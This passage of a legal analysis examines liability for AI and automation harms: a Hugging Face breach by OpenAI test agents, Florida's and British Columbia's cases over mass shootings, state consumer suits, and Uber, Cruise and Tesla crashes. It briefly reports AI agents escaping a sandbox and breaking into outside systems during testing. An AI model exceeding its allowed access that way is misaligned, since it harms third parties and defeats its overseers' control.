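The responsible corporate officer doctrine doesn't apply to the Hugging Face breach, because it requires a statute that allows conviction without intent, as federal food and drug law does, and Congress hasn't passed one for AI. If it did, the likely defendant would be the executive with the power to stop a dangerous test. That person might argue that they couldn't have prevented the breach, since the agents escaped through an unknown flaw. The prosecutor could answer that the power to cancel the test was enough.

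Critics consider this unfair to individuals. Mondaq cites rulings that due process generally forbids imprisoning someone for another person's act without proof of personal blame, and that a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoing is not enough. The objection is stronger for AI because even its makers cannot reliably predict its behaviour. An executive can order staff to keep rats out of a warehouse and check that they did, but nobody can yet inspect a model and confirm that it will stay in its sandbox.

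Strict criminal liability for the company would go furthest, because it could be convicted even if it had taken precautions. Slabe argues against it because convicting careful laboratories along with careless ones would make a conviction mean less and could discourage useful work. Safety testing is an obvious example, since a developer that faced prosecution for any escape might choose not to test how well its models could hack.

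None of these reforms could make the July breach a crime. The Constitution forbids Congress and the states to punish people for something that was legal when they did it, so a new offence would apply only to later incidents.

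## Florida's cases against OpenAI over a university shooting

Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, almost three months before the Hugging Face breach. The state suspects that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, helped a student plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Unlike the breach, in which nobody is known to have wanted the harm, this case involves a gunman who did. Prosecutors are asking whether OpenAI shares his guilt because ChatGPT answered his questions.

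No prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI by December. Florida has also sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval.

### From the shooting to the lawsuits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba and injured six other people on the university's campus in Tallahassee. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was then a 20-year-old student there. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and in April 2026 they expected his trial that autumn, according to the television station WPTV (2026).

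OpenAI says that after it learned of the shooting, it found an account it believed was Ikner's and told the police. The chat records were public by April 2026. According to WPTV, they include questions from the hours before the attack about suicide, when the student union was busiest, how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims it takes to attract media attention. In its civil *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office also alleges that minutes before Ikner opened fire, ChatGPT explained how his pistol worked. The office took several of these exchanges from a lawsuit by a victim's widow, and no court has yet made findings about them in the cases against OpenAI.

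Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a civil investigation in early April. On April 21 he announced a parallel criminal investigation, Newsmax (2026) reports. Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when more people would be on campus, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

Florida then filed its civil suit on June 1 in a state court in Highlands County. The suit names five OpenAI entities and Altman, contains ten counts and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida mainly accuses OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and of designing it to agree with users and keep them talking. The university shooting is only one of the suit's examples. The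 state wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he chose which features to release.

OpenAI tried to move the suit to federal court. Florida had expressly stated that it was making no federal claims, and in September a federal judge sent the case back, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. About two weeks later, Uthmeier asked the state court for an injunction.

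| Proceeding | Began | Main accusation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's criminal investigation | April 21, 2026 | ChatGPT helped the gunman commit murder | No known charge against OpenAI |
| Suits by victims and their families, federal court | By May 2026 | ChatGPT helped the gunman and was a defective product | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |
| Florida's civil suit, state court | June 1, 2026 | Deceptive marketing, unsafe design and public nuisance | No known ruling on the merits |
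| Florida's request for a temporary injunction | September 28, 2026 | OpenAI endangers Floridians and cannot control its models | No known ruling |

### Whether a human adviser would face a murder charge

*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), from the Florida Attorney General's Office, quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" and sets out his legal theory. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is a principal, meaning the law treats them as if they had committed it themselves. The helper does not have to be at the scene, but someone must have committed or attempted the crime.

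Because of the word "counsels", a person can become a principal just by giving advice. But Florida's standard jury instruction requires "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". The adviser must have meant the words to help, and they must actually have helped. Florida's Supreme Court stated much the same rule in Staten v. State (1988), a case about a getaway driver.

Suppose a gun shop clerk explains how a pistol works, a university employee tells a visitor when the student union is crowded, and a criminologist describes which shootings become national news. If a killer uses all three answers, none of the three is guilty, because none of them wanted anyone to die.

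The case is harder if one friend answers all those questions in a single day, along with questions about suicide and a shooting at the university. The friend would then have good reason to suspect an attack. A prosecutor could argue that someone who keeps answering after that wants the attack to succeed. The defence would say that the friend mistook the questions for morbid curiosity, and a jury that believed this would have to acquit.

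Uthmeier could find some support in a California case, People v. Lauria (1967), about a man who ran a telephone answering service that he knew prostitutes were using. The appeals court held that his knowledge did not make him part of a conspiracy. It added that the answer might be different for a very serious crime, such as extorting a ransom, if the operator knew about it and kept providing the service. Florida courts don't have to follow that remark, and it covers only operators who actually know of the crime.

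Uthmeier's claim is therefore plausible for a person who recognised the plan and kept helping, but wrong for a person who only gave the same answers. A murder charge would depend on what the person understood and wanted, whereas Uthmeier has described what ChatGPT wrote.

Manslaughter would be an easier charge to apply to a careless adviser, because Florida's statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence" and doesn't require an intent to kill. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their son murdered four students at his school. But the Crumbleys had given him access to the gun, and the school had called them in over a violent drawing on the morning of the attack. So far, nobody at OpenAI is known to have had nearly as much knowledge of the danger Ikner posed.

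### Whose knowledge counts when the adviser is a chatbot

ChatGPT is not a person and cannot be a principal in a crime. Uthmeier said he was considering criminal liability for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026). As with the Hugging Face breach, prosecutors would need to find an employee with the necessary intent.

The engineers who built ChatGPT are unlikely candidates. They presumably knew that some of its hundreds of millions of users would be violent, but that is different from wanting one of them to carry out a massacre. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), a civil case under federal terrorism law, the US Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack merely by failing to remove the group from services they knew it used. OpenAI is somewhat more exposed, because ChatGPT wrote individual answers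 to Ikner, whereas Twitter mostly hosted other people's posts. But no engineer read Ikner's questions before ChatGPT answered them, or chose what it said.

An employee who reviewed Ikner's chats before the shooting would be a much better candidate. OpenAI's statement suggests it identified the account only afterwards, though it does not rule out an earlier automated warning. If a reviewer had read the conversation and left the account open, prosecutors could at least argue that a human at the company knew about the danger, but they would still have to prove that the reviewer wanted the attack to happen.

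The first criminal subpoena does not seem well designed to find such a person. The published list covers OpenAI's policies on threats and on cooperation with police, organisational charts, public statements and the names of employees working on ChatGPT. It does not include warnings about Ikner's account or employees' messages about him. Prosecutors could use the names to find witnesses and ask for those records later. But the policies would mostly help show carelessness, which is more useful in the civil suit. The Florida Attorney General's Office said in June that the criminal investigation was continuing.

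In September, Uthmeier called for new criminal penalties on technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He made the proposal more than four months into the investigation, which may mean his office doubts that existing law is enough. A new offence could let prosecutors convict a company without proving that an employee was guilty, but it could not apply to the 2025 shooting.

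It would be hard to decide when software "aids" a crime. A map app that guides a robber to a bank helps him in the ordinary sense, but few people would want to convict its maker. Legislators would probably need to require some form of fault, such as ignoring clear signs that a user was planning violence.

### OpenAI's defences

After the criminal investigation opened, OpenAI said that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime" and called the chatbot a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use legitimately every day (quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, 2026).

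OpenAI has made more detailed arguments in the separate federal suits by victims and their families. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of them, arguing that chatbots are not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime and that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by November 25 OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

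**Causation** is a serious problem for a plaintiff seeking compensation for the shooting. OpenAI can argue that the gunman made his own decision and could have found the same facts in a manual or through a search engine. Florida's complaint quotes only one answer about crowds, which mentions Friday evenings, but the attack took place on a Thursday. The full records may contain an answer that matches the attack more closely.

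The plaintiffs can reply that a third party's crime does not always break the chain of causation, especially if the defendant could have foreseen it. They can also argue that a search engine would not have held a long, agreeable conversation with him. This argument makes their case partly about the chatbot's design and less about whether the facts were available elsewhere.

Causation matters less to the criminal theory. A helper can be guilty even if the crime would have happened anyway, just as someone who lends a burglar a ladder is guilty although the burglar could have bought one. Florida's civil claim about deceptive advertising also doesn't depend on who caused the shooting, because the state can instead try to prove that the advertisements misled consumers.

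Free speech is another defence. The widow of one victim has told the federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, Capriel (2026) reports in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Constitution generally protects publishing facts, even those that criminals find useful, but not deliberately helping with a particular crime.

In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its argument, that it intended to help murderers. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the precedent would help Florida only if prosecutors could prove intent, which they already need to do for the murder charge.

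Courts might instead decide that ChatGPT's answers are not protected speech, or that the claims concern its design rather than its words. Neither point is settled, though the Florida judge who let the product claim against Character Technologies go forward in 2025 was also unwilling, at that early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

OpenAI could also invoke Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But ChatGPT generated the disputed answers itself, so the law may give OpenAI little protection. Congressman Jimmy Patronis of Florida cited the shooting when he called for the law's repeal, according to WPTV.

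### The request to stop new models

Uthmeier's September request for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the lawsuit continues, contains six proposed orders. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), one would forbid OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval. The others would make the company:

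- stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- stop collecting data from Florida children under 13 without proper notice
- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy
- stop suggesting that it has human attributes it lacks
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

To get a temporary injunction in Florida, an applicant must ordinarily show that it is likely to win the case, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, that it has no adequate alternative such as damages, and that the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier argues that under the state's consumer protection law he has to show only a "clear legal right" to relief, by showing that he is likely to win, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. Florida appeals courts have accepted a relaxed test in some cases where a statute lets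 the state seek an injunction. If the judge agrees with Uthmeier, the decision will depend mainly on whether Florida is likely to win.

The orders about users fit the lawsuit fairly well. If the state can show that OpenAI made misleading claims to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, a judge could order the company to stop making them. The order about prolonging conversations would be harder to enforce, because a useful follow-up question also keeps a user talking.

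The order about new models has a much weaker connection to the case. EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that in June the state asked the court to declare OpenAI's marketing, promotion, sale and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance. In September, Uthmeier relied partly on the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, which happened after Florida sued and involved agents in internal training or testing. Evidence of such breaches, including an agent's break-in at an Australian statistics website, does not show that ChatGPT deceived parents in Florida.

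The state's best argument is that OpenAI cannot honestly call its products safe if it cannot control its models. Uthmeier writes that the company admits to providing "a service without fully knowing how it works". He could add that today's experimental model may become next year's ChatGPT. These arguments would support a court order on advertising or releasing a model much more strongly than they would support one on training a model. OpenAI also says it never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face damage.

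Another limit is that an injunction might not apply outside Florida. Tom's Hardware doubts that it would, noting that the provision Uthmeier cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". A court can sometimes order a company to change what it does in another state, but a Florida judge might hesitate to use a state consumer law to supervise laboratories in California. A narrower order could bar OpenAI from offering a new model to Floridians until an independent reviewer had approved it.

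Uthmeier also quotes OpenAI's leaders. Paul Christiano, a new board member, had warned of "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that humans could keep control of them. Uthmeier concludes that the company has "asked the government to tie them to the mast".

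Such statements are good evidence of danger, but a company can support regulation of its industry without agreeing to a court order against itself. OpenAI said it wanted policies that covered every developer. Three days before Uthmeier filed the request, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The pause makes an emergency order seem less urgent, though Florida can respond that OpenAI alone decides when to resume.

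In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without reporting a decision. The judge could grant some of the orders about users and refuse the one about new models.

### British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge

British Columbia has stronger evidence that people at OpenAI knew about a dangerous user. On September 21, the Canadian province sued the company and Altman in federal court in San Francisco over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400. The shooter killed two family members at home and then six people at a secondary school. The suit alleges negligence, a defective product, and aiding and abetting a mass shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*.

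OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account by June 2025 because of chats about gun violence. British Columbia alleges that the company's reviewers saw a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The company closed the account, and the shooter continued on a second one. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026) describes these allegations and reports that Altman later apologised for not alerting the police.

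If the province can prove this, it will have shown that a person knew of the danger, which Florida's public evidence does not show. But knowing in June that a user was dangerous does not mean knowing about an attack eight months later, and a manager who decides not to call the police does not necessarily want anyone to die. Negligence is therefore a better claim than aiding and abetting.

Even a negligence claim requires a legal duty, and American law does not usually require people to warn others about what a third person might do. California made an exception in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976), after a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman and then killed her. The court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. British Columbia would need to persuade a judge that OpenAI had a similar duty, although a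 chatbot user is not a patient and the company may not have known whom the shooter would attack. OpenAI's privacy policy allowed it to contact the police but did not require it to.

The province wants money for the emergency response and a new school. It also wants the shooter's chat logs and changes to ChatGPT. There was no known ruling by December. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that prosecutors can hold AI companies responsible for crimes arising from their technology.

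### The eight states' consumer suits

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at serious risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Under this theory, the states do not have to show that OpenAI shared a gunman's intent or that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

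The states avoid one of Florida's problems because they included OpenAI's hacking agents in their suits from the start. They connect the agents to consumers by alleging that OpenAI misled people about how well it tested ChatGPT for safety, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. They would still have to show that failures in tests of research models made OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT misleading.

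OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT. It also says its review of misaligned models has found nothing close to the July breach. The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Arab News notes that all the states' allegations may concern earlier events. The states doubt that the new version is any safer, and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended. A court can still impose penalties for past deception, but it would need evidence about the version children use now before ordering changes to ChatGPT.

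## Crashes of automated cars at Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Most of the 2026 cases over AI agents are still open, but three older crashes of automated cars have led to a conviction, a criminal settlement and a jury verdict. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and prosecutors won a conviction against the safety driver but not the company. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and Cruise paid a criminal fine for leaving the dragging out of a report. In 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash in Florida.

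The Uber car had an employee at the wheel, the Tesla had a customer and the Cruise car had nobody, which explains much of the difference in who was held responsible.

### Why prosecutors charged Uber's driver but not Uber

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when an Uber car that was driving itself hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A television show was streaming on her phone for the whole trip, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her lawyers said she was looking at a messaging app for Uber's employees while the show played (Fox News, 2023).

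The criminal case against Uber ended before the one against Vasquez began. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to Jones Day (2019), so it asked another county to decide on charges. On March 4, 2019, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She returned the case to the first office and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen.

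One possible reason is Arizona's law on corporate crime. To convict a company of a felony such as negligent homicide, a prosecutor generally has to show that its directors or senior managers committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime. Vasquez was a junior employee, and her use of the phone broke Uber's rules.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence that the court could later reclassify as a misdemeanour, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation.

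In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Vasquez meant to hit anyone.

### What federal investigators found about Uber's choices

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates crashes but does not assign legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the driver's distraction as the probable cause. In a night test at the crash site, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian, Herzberg, or at least to brake.

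But the investigators also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for contributing to the crash. They identified several decisions that made it more likely or more severe:

- The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's drivers routinely encountered people doing so.
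- Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a collision, even though slowing down might have made the collision less severe.
- The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber switched them off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars interfered with each other.
- In autumn 2017 Uber reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it put more test cars on the road.
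- A camera filmed the driver, but managers rarely checked the video. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

Uber also knew that its drivers used their phones. In the 11 months to February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. In a negligence suit, this would have been strong evidence that Uber could have foreseen that a driver would be distracted. No jury considered this evidence, because Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*.

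Polk cleared Uber more than eight months before the NTSB published these findings. Her letter did not bar prosecutors from charging the company later, but they never did. The findings might have helped a prosecutor argue that senior managers had recklessly tolerated the danger, though removing the second crew member was a business decision, not a crime in itself.

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state a week later. Before the crash, Arizona had not required companies to apply for approval or show that their tests were safe. The NTSB lists the state's weak oversight as another contributing factor.

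When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and left the Volvo's braking system on. The cars drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Uber also simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. The simulation suggests that a safer design was possible, but Uber ran the test itself. Evidence rules also usually stop plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove earlier fault.

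### Cruise's crash and its incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its sensors failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Cruise employees spoke to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, the next morning. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, they did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties prevented that part from playing.

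That afternoon Cruise filed a mandatory written report, which had to describe events before, during and after the crash. The report left out the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but did not correct the written account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

### Permit suspension as a remedy

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, 22 days after the crash. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it only the video up to the initial stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The state's Public Utilities Commission suspended the company's permission to carry passengers in driverless cars the same day.

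The department could suspend Cruise's driverless operations without proving a crime or waiting for a trial. Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return, so delay hurt the company. The suspension was fairly narrow, because Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, although California had no authority outside the state.

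Cruise's fines came later and were small. It settled with the Public Utilities Commission for $112,500 in 2024. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million that September for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Together with the $500,000 criminal fine, the penalties came to about $2.1 million. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more, since it could not earn money from driverless rides in its home city.

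### What the criminal case against Cruise covered

In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the offence and entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise paid the fine, ran a safety compliance programme, cooperated with investigators and reported to the prosecutors every year. If Cruise breaks the agreement before November 2027, prosecutors can take the case to court.

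Prosecutors charged Cruise over the omission of the dragging from its first report, not over the dragging itself. No one at Cruise had told the car to move with a woman underneath it, and a faulty detection system is not by itself a federal crime. If the report had included one accurate sentence about the dragging, prosecutors would have had no false record to charge. The crime of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was also concealment.

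Cruise was penalized for an incomplete report even though NHTSA had the full video. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving a regulator thousands of pages of an agent's logs with a summary that leaves out the worst event.

Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone in the Cruise case. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California gave Cruise credit for ensuring the employees responsible no longer worked there and for publishing the findings of its internal investigation. The company also waived legal privilege over some documents, letting prosecutors see confidential material it could have withheld.

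### How the Benavides jury divided the fault

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

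Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, but let them argue that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. She also allowed them to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. She found that a jury could conclude Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" (Fortune, 2025).

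The plaintiffs criticised Tesla for a design that let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not made for, checked their attention through the steering wheel instead of a camera, and did not brake automatically for obstacles outside the car's lane.

In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla responds that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla says the car gave him one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. It also argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

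Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Because she was not driving, jurors could not blame her for misusing the car.

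In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School (2025) reports. The jury valued Angulo's losses at $70 million and those of Benavides's family at about $59 million. Tesla's compensatory damages were therefore:

($70 million + $59 million) × 0.33 = $42.57 million.

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists compensatory damages of $23.1 million for Angulo and $19.5 million for Benavides's estate. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. *Benavides v. Tesla* gives the total as $242.57 million.

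In Florida, each wrongdoer in a case like this pays only its own share of the compensation, so the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's 67%, about $86 million, from Tesla. McGee had settled with them separately.

### The state of the appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Insurance Journal also reports that Tesla was expected to appeal. No appeals court was known to have ruled by December 2026.

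The punitive damages look most vulnerable. In 2025 a Florida appeals court held that the family of another man killed in an Autopilot crash could not seek them, because Tesla's features were state of the art and the company had repeatedly warned drivers. Federal courts generally must follow state courts on questions of state law. Before the trial, Bloom said the state case was different because it appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the danger.

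Tesla has also made several arguments for a smaller award. Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, and Tesla says the court should calculate the cap from its 33% share. The table shows what Tesla would owe if each argument succeeded.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judgment stands | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
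| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| Punitive damages limited to the amount of Tesla's share | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |
| No punitive damages | $42.57 million | None | $42.57 million |
| No punitive damages, and the victims' total losses cut to $69 million | $22.77 million | None | $22.77 million |

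Tesla also wants a judgment that it owes nothing or, failing that, a new trial. Before the trial, it refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The refusal now looks like an expensive mistake, although Tesla would pay less than $60 million if the court threw out the punitive damages.

### How the missing crash data came back

When a Tesla crashes, its computer gathers video and other data into a file called a snapshot. Tesla can use the file to make an augmented video, which shows what the car's systems were detecting and planning before the crash, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The plaintiffs wanted the snapshot, but for years Tesla told them it did not have the file.

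In fact, McGee's car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments of the crash. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that Tesla's server automatically confirmed receipt of the file and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. An Autopilot engineer later testified that someone at Tesla had probably also taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

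About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One ran the central screen, and the other ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. A technician there copied data from the screen's computer to a thumb drive and told the investigator the data was corrupted. He later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the Autopilot computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching it on could have started software updates that overwrote the snapshot.

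By 2024 the plaintiffs were preparing for trial without the file. That summer their lawyers recovered the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected that this could destroy the evidence. After long negotiations, the two sides agreed to let him examine the data himself.

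In October 2024 the lawyers flew him to Miami, where he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents on his laptop in a Starbucks near the airport. He used a copy so that nothing he did could alter the original. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and a record that Tesla's server had received the snapshot. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

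That statement is hard to reconcile with the engineer's testimony about a deletion. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything. Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but she made Tesla repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data.

In another Florida case, a state judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two discovery orders from 2023, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla had handed over 123,000 pages of testing documents, photos and videos four days before the hearing on whether to punish it.

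### What the recovered data did at trial

The hacker used the data to make an annotated video for the jury. In it, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but still plans a path through the spot where the couple are standing. At 62 mph a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so the system had very little time left when it detected the pedestrian.

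Both sides used the video. The plaintiffs said it showed that the car detected the danger but failed to warn the driver that the road was ending. Smith said it showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been looking ahead, and called it "amazingly helpful" to Tesla.

The story of the missing file may have hurt Tesla more than the file's contents did. Tesla complains that the plaintiffs called three witnesses only to discuss how it had handled the data. Bloom eventually ruled that this evidence was irrelevant to punitive damages, but she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed a "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. She refused Tesla's requests for a mistrial or a corrective instruction to the jury.

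Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, told the press after the trial that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably affected the verdict significantly. But Tesla benefits from this claim because it wants a new trial on this ground, and Cummings was not in the jury room. Bloom's decision in February means she thought the evidence about the car was enough to support the verdict.

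### Who paid, for what and how long it took

| Who | For what | Result | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's safety driver | Recklessly endangering the pedestrian | Three years' probation | 5 years and 4 months |
| Uber | No criminal charge | A prosecutor cleared it; it reportedly settled with the family | About 1 year until the prosecutor's decision |
| Cruise | Unsafe driverless cars and misleading information | California suspended its permits | 22 days |
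| Cruise | Incomplete reports to NHTSA | $1.5 million fine | About 1 year |
| Cruise | A false record meant to influence an investigation | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement | 13 months |
| Tesla | Defective design and inadequate warnings | $242.57 million verdict, not yet final | 6 years and 3 months |

Vasquez was the only person convicted in these cases, and she had no say in how Uber designed the car or staffed its tests. A civil jury imposed the largest penalty, although Florida requires stronger evidence for punitive damages than for compensation.

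### How far the comparison holds for AI agents

California could stop Cruise quickly because it already required a permit for driverless cars. OpenAI needed no such permit to run ExploitGym, so officials had none to suspend after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's pause more closely resembles Uber's decision to stop road tests, since each company chose when and how to resume, although Arizona's suspension kept Uber from deciding on its own to return to that state's roads. A permit system for AI tests would be harder to enforce than one for cars, because an agent in a private data centre is harder to see than a car on a public road.

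**Human supervision** also differed between the two cases. Vasquez had one car to watch and a rule against using her phone. OpenAI's staff were responsible for about 1,200 agents, and no one was watching each of them. The employees whose role was closest to hers investigated the June 27 alert and advised that the test could continue. They may have misjudged the danger, but they are not known to have broken any rule. Endangerment also requires a risk of death or physical injury, which a break-in at a software company would not ordinarily create.

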